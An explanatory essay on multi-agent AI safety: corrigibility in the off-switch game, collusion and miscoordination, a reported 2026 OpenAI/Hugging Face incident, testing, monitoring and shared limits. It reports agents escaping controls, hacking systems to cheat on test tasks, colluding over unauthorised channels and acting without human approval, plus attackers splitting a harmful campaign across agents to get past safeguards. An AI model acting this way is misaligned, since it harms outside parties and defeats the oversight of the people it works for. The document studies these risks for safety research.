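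An agent can't always solve this by reasoning harder. Heng (2026) proves in *Global Coherence* that an agent can guarantee a valid action only if some single action is valid in every situation consistent with what it sees. Suppose a company owes customers $15 for a failed delivery, unless the credit would take them over the $40 cap. A billing agent that can't see earlier credits can't tell a customer who has received nothing from one who has received $30. It should credit the first and refuse the second, so any fixed rule will be wrong for one of them.

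Agents that share a limit may exceed it even when they can see the running total. In one of Heng's experiments, three agents with separate roles shared a limit of 20 command runs. They exceeded it in all five trials when they couldn't see the total, and in four out of five when they could. When the software refused the 21st command, every trial stopped at exactly 20. Five trials are too few to establish precise rates, but the last result doesn't depend on how the agents behave, because the software made it impossible to exceed the limit.

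Dividing a task among agents can also weaken ethical limits. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks, set in a consultancy and a software team. The teams were better at achieving business goals but followed their behavioural standards less closely. Agents working on narrow parts of a task dropped constraints that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. People can exploit this. Anderson describes a hacking group that got past Anthropic's safeguards by splitting a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents.

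### Two agents and an off switch

An agent is corrigible if it accepts human correction, including a decision to switch it off. Researchers study this with the off-switch game, in which an agent can act, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. Acting is worth u to both the agent and the human, and switching off is worth nothing. The human knows u, but the agent is uncertain about it, so it has a reason to wait and let the human stop a harmful action. However, the human sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

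e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, count an agent as corrigible if it expects to do at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. If its beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is true when

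|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An uncertain agent therefore defers to the human, but a confident one may not, especially if it thinks the human is unreliable.

Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. The two agents choose at the same time, can't communicate, and know each other's beliefs. They will receive the same payoff but may disagree about how large it will be. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it is corrigible when the other agent is off.

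In their example, each agent controls one advertising campaign and can launch it without the human's approval. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget between them and the payoff is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. β is 1. The table shows the payoffs each agent expects, with Agent 1's listed first.

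| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If Agent 2 is off, Agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. Agent 2 does the same when Agent 1 is off, so both agents would appear corrigible if tested separately. But if both are waiting, Agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, because it expects 0.10 instead of 0.03. The only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to launch without asking. An agent that waits gives the human a chance to run only the other agent's campaign, and the waiting agent expects that to lose money.

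The margins are small, and the result concerns incentives, not the behaviour of real systems. It also depends on the human making mistakes, because neither agent would lose anything by waiting if the human always chose the best option. Under Agrawal and colleagues' condition, each agent in this example would wait even if the other launched, provided that β was below about 0.42.

Corrigibility carries over to the group if the total payoff is the sum of the agents' separate contributions. The other agent's contribution is then the same whether the first agent acts, waits or switches off, so it cancels out of the comparison. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, but corrigibility can fail if the payoffs depart slightly from a sum. Suppose an agent expects 0.4 from its own action, and acting together brings a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent acts, the first agent expects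 to add 0.55 by acting too. This is above the limit of 0.5 when β and σ are both 1, so the first agent acts without waiting.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides group failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, like the learners that settled for a reward of 7 in the climbing game when they could have reached 11. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when three Claude agents fought over one program. In collusion, agents cooperate where people don't want them to, as in a price cartel. The paper also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

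| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things or hide what they know | A billing agent can't see another agent's credits |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection spreads | One agent's mistaken note ends up in the others' documents |
| Selection pressures | Training or customer choice favours harmful behaviour | A company that judges sellers only by profit keeps those that fix prices |
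| Destabilising dynamics | Agents' reactions to each other build up | Agents reinstall competing versions of a program faster and faster |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe | Two hunters settle for hare although both prefer stag |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Agents combine discoveries to do something none could do alone |
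| Multi-agent security | Groups create new opportunities for attack | A hacker splits a harmful job into harmless-looking parts |

A remedy for one kind of failure can make another more likely. A private channel would help two hunters agree to hunt stag, but in Anthropic's pricing experiment one helped sellers agree on minimum prices. The ability to make binding promises would help agents that don't trust each other, but an agent could also use it to make binding threats.

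Anderson describes similar trade-offs in training. Rewarding agents for their individual contributions to a team gives them a reason to exaggerate their work or hide it from others who might copy it. Training agents to resist exploitation may also make them less willing to accept correction. If misconduct still earns rewards, adding an AI grader to penalise it may teach agents to hide it. A developer that improves its agents' teamwork therefore needs to retest them in markets and other settings where teamwork would do harm.

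### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find answers to their test tasks. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had intended them to work independently, but they communicated through unauthorised channels.

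It is unclear how much the group changed its members' behaviour. OpenAI reports that agents adopted goals from one another. One agent hesitated because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. But Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the shared messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have attracted agents that were misbehaving anyway. OpenAI's figures partly support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. Some agents also refused to take part after reading the messages.

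The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated independently. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the shared messages to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures show how many agents took part, but not whether other agents influenced them or they were already inclined to act this way. A better test would give some agents access to the messages and withhold it from otherwise identical ones. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI dates the first such message to May.

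Being in a group more clearly affected what the agents could do, because they shared discoveries and continued each other's work. OpenAI believes their unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams, which suggests that training agents to avoid miscoordination can encourage collusion.

### Testing groups

Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents with varied partners and in open-ended simulations. Developers still do little of this. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the only multiagent tests in developers' published model reports were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

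No test programme can cover every possible group. With ten types of partner, an agent could face 715 combinations of four partners, and running 3,000 episodes with each would take more than two million episodes. Testers therefore have to search for dangerous combinations, for example by training partners to provoke a failure, as researchers did with Go programs. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a failure with other partners.

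Companies can also examine the records of a whole workflow. Ma and colleagues built an AI auditor that detected all 44 known failures in a set of 100 runs. Other agents then used its findings to repair the workflows. Afterward, the customer service agents stayed within the $40 cap in all 20 new runs. Across five workflows, the original failures recurred in only three of 100 runs, but new audits reported 28 other problems and two possible ones. Repairing one interaction therefore does not establish that the whole workflow is safe.

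### Different models, identity and access

Using different models reduces the chance that agents and their monitors will fail together. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one task in 100 and its monitor misses one in 20 of those cases. If these errors are independent, misconduct goes unnoticed in one task in 2,000. If the monitor has the same blind spots as the agent, misconduct could go unnoticed in as many as one task in 100. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family for this reason. Using different models is less useful against the broken spending cap, which occurred with every model that Ma and colleagues tested.

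Identity checks would help an agent verify who sent a message and whether the sender was authorised to give instructions. Since the incident, OpenAI has been training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Reputation could also discourage bad behaviour, but only if agents keep their identities. Anthropic notes that agents currently have "no reputation to lose". An agent that can return under a new name can escape a bad record. Even if an agent keeps its name, a model update may change its behaviour, so that its good record describes a policy it no longer follows.

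Limits on shared access have the most direct evidence in their favour, having worked in Heng's command budget and in Ma and colleagues' repaired workflows. In the repaired version of the workflow that had leaked restricted information, agents passed the original requester's permissions along with each request. In 20 new runs, they disclosed nothing without authorisation and still answered every request.

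A company has to know which limit it needs and enforce it in a way that agents can't evade. *The Irreversibility Budget* proposes a shared ledger that estimates the potential loss from each irreversible action and blocks any action that would take the total over the limit. The ledger can't rely on the agents' own reports because, as in the paper's example, a compromised tool could split a large order into small ones or describe it as something less risky. Dividing the limit among the agents in advance is simpler, but it can leave part of the limit unused. If each of the five customer service agents could give a customer only $8, the total could never exceed $40, but a customer who contacted only one agent could get at most $8.

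### Who can apply the controls

A company can impose such limits on its own agents but not on everyone else's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared the report for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026. The last column applies the tiers to a spending limit.

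| Tier | Who governs the agents | How a shared spending limit could work |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | The organisation enforces it in its own software |
| Federated | Several organisations with agreed rules | They agree on a common ledger and who will run it |
| Open | No central authority | Each organisation can limit only its own agents |

The report is most useful for identifying who could act on each risk and where nobody can. The gaps it lists include methods for testing groups of agents and standards for agent identity. But it mainly organises existing research, so it provides no new evidence that the controls work. It also makes no policy recommendations.

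### How far individual alignment can go

Alignment research has mostly tried to make individual models behave well, and there is a reasonable argument that this will provide most of the safety needed when many agents interact. When OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure in the same kind of task, the instructions and surrounding software from its public ChatGPT product could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This is evidence that safeguards on individual agents can help, although the improvement came from the agent's set-up and not from better training. Some agents in the incident refused to join although no one was stopping them, and nearly all of Claude Mythos 5's conflicts over a shared program ended in a truce.

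If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of starting an attack and decide independently, at least one almost certainly will. Reducing each agent's chance a hundredfold, to 0.01%, lowers the probability that any of them starts one to about 10%. That is a large improvement, but it may not be enough. If one attacker can recruit the others, there may still be a 10% chance of a large attack.

Groups of agents have misbehaved even when their members seemed acceptable alone, which is evidence against relying on individual alignment. Shen and colleagues' teams behaved worse than single agents, and Ma and colleagues' agents broke a cap while each used its own authority. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that well-behaved agents will also have to compete with badly behaved ones. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the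 other ten return with all the fish. If nobody penalises those ten, fewer boats may turn back next time. Bariach and Law still consider individual alignment essential, but want equal investment in the rules and incentives of the environments that agents share.

Individual alignment probably helps most when an agent can recognise the harm by itself, such as breaking into another company's server. It helps less when many acceptable actions add up to harm, because an agent may see only its own actions. An enforced limit works better in that case, if someone has the authority to impose it. Nobody has that authority in an open environment, so a company has to rely mainly on the behaviour of its own agents, which are also more likely to meet others that behave badly.
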